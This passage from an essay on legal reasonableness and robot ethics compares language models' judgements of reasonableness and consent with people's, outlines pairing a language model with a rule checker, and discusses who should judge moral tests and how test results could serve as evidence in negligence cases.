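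The models ranked the two factors correctly, except for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but exaggerated the weight of both. When they weren't asked to play a person, they gave cost even more weight, 6.75 points. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters.

That is a serious limitation for a robot with conflicting duties, because the outcome depends on how much each duty matters. A robot that gave custom twice its usual weight would too readily copy the practices of a careless trade, such as the tug owners' practice of going without radios.

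A second replication had a similar result. A shop assistant lies to a customer, either about what he is buying or about the reward points he wants from the purchase. People think the lie about points matters more to the customer, yet they also think he consented more fully in that case. Seven of eight models also rated consent higher for the lie about points, but their ratings were much lower overall. On a seven-point scale, people's average consent ratings were 3.7 for the lie about the product and 4.7 for the lie about points, while the models' were 2.1 and 2.4. A robot that used such a model to judge whether its owner had really agreed to something would too often get the answer "no".

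*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* compares 26 models with 500 people on 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times. These are some of the median answers for the reasonable amount:

| Quantity | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
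| Weeks of waiting before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Overall, the study concludes that the models track people fairly well, which seems right on many questions. But the models leaned towards the government and companies, and 90 days is nine times as long as 10. They may have been recalling law. American immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so a model could produce that number without any sense of what is reasonable. The models also agreed with each other far more than people did. Most of them replaced the standard of reasonable notice from a landlord with a fixed rule of exactly 24 hours, a figure that appears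 in several American states' laws.

The answers were also a little closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with degrees than to everyone else's. Critics of the reasonable person standard already think it favours these groups. A separate study, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025), concluded that models may decide more consistently than human jurors, but aren't free of bias and may interpret some features of a case differently.

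### Joining a language model to rules

A model that knows roughly what people care about could work with a logical program that keeps track of duties. An engineer could divide the work like this:

1. The model looks at the scene and answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether anybody is in danger or the user is highly distressed.
2. A program turns the answers into predicates.
3. A rule checker derives the duties and looks for contradictions.
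4. A ranking chooses an act, and the checker blocks it if a rule forbids it absolutely.

The model helps with the curtain rule, for example, because somebody has to judge whether the user is highly distressed. The model can at least give an answer that most people might accept, and the engineer can read that answer in a log and dispute it.

Small mistakes add up, however. If the model answers each of ten questions correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time. The checker can catch a contradiction, such as a report that a child is both in the water and on the bank, but it can't catch an error that contradicts nothing, such as mistaking the child for a doll. Waldner and colleagues' cube-pushing arm, which combined legal rules with a learned model of the world (not a language model), had this problem and broke the law mostly because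 it got the cube's position wrong.

The result also depends on which questions the engineer asks. If she asks only whether someone is in the water, the rules must still determine what is reasonable. If she asks the model which act is reasonable, the rules add almost nothing, and nobody can trace the verdict. Questions between these extremes seem most useful. Hooker and Kim's principle about the ambulance siren suggests a way to find them, because it turns a plan into a factual question about what would happen if every driver did the same, and a survey or a model can estimate the answer.

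A system that combines rules with a language model is also easier to test than a language model alone. An examiner can give the rules a correct description of a scene and check whether they produce the right duty, then show the model the scene and check whether it produces the right description. If the robot leaves a child in the pond, these tests will show her whether to repair the rules or the model.

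### Who sits on the jury

Tests have relied on very different groups of people to judge what is reasonable. The Andersons use ethicists, and the ETHICS dataset uses paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025) describes a technique for collecting moral judgements about driving to train self-driving cars. The researchers validated it on philosophers, the most critical audience they could think of. Philosophers are good at finding flaws in a question, but their judgements about driving may not be typical.

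If a jury decides which answers are right, a manufacturer could pass the test by picking a jury that favors it. Starting with obvious cases reduces this risk, because most juries agree about them. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave their test of everyday morality to people in India, the answers matched the official labels 93.9% of the time. In the other 6% or so, the "right" answer may depend partly on who wrote it, or someone may have misread the question.

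Welsh suggests using settings for those cases. He thinks a buyer could choose a local moral code in much the same way that someone installing a database in Saudi Arabia can choose an Arabic interface. The researchers in the UAB article suggest that the world may eventually need an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. Either approach would help with pork in the kitchen, but not much with two people who share a pavement and disagree about how close a robot may come, since the robot can't have a separate setting for each. A developer should at least publish the results for different groups of people instead of one average.

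### When the majority is careless

Even a perfectly chosen jury could be wrong. If most people approved of leaving barges unattended in a storm, a test based on their opinions would pass a robot that did so. Tobia found that people place the reasonable between the average and the ideal, so asking what is reasonable isn't the same as asking what is usual. This helps a little, but people's ideals can be bad too.

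Arbel responds by separating kinds of legal question. Some are about what ordinary people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and the majority's view nearly settles these. Others are about values that courts may put above public opinion, such as constitutional rights. Negligence involves both. For negligence, he would have models estimate lay opinion and leave the final judgement to people, who would have to justify departing from the estimate.

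This seems right for robots as well, provided that the developer decides where to depart from the majority's view before seeing how the robot scores. If she rejects that view only when her robot fails, she is changing the test to suit the robot rather than correcting public opinion.

### A test result in court

Suppose a robot that passed 30,000 test cases injures someone, and its manufacturer offers the result as evidence of reasonable care. Like a good safety record, the result wouldn't excuse a particular act. It could still be relevant to whether the company took care in designing the robot, just as custom was relevant in the tug owners' case without deciding it. Before letting a jury hear expert evidence, American federal courts often consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. A manufacturer could answer both questions if it had used fresh, secret cases,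 but it couldn't give a useful error rate if its robot had only passed the company's own list.

It would probably be harder to persuade a court to admit evidence that 1,000 simulated jurors approved of what the robot did, since judging its conduct is the real jurors' job. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), two law scholars, examine the risks of simulating juries with AI and look for a responsible way to do it. A company could more safely use simulated jurors before the robot goes on sale, to find behaviour that people might object to, and then put those cases to real people.

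Test results can also count against a robot's maker, much as the warnings Menlove ignored counted against him. If a robot failed a test with a silent child under water and its maker sold it anyway, the maker's records would show that the maker knew of the danger. Avoiding such tests wouldn't protect the maker, because a court can also consider what the maker should have found out.
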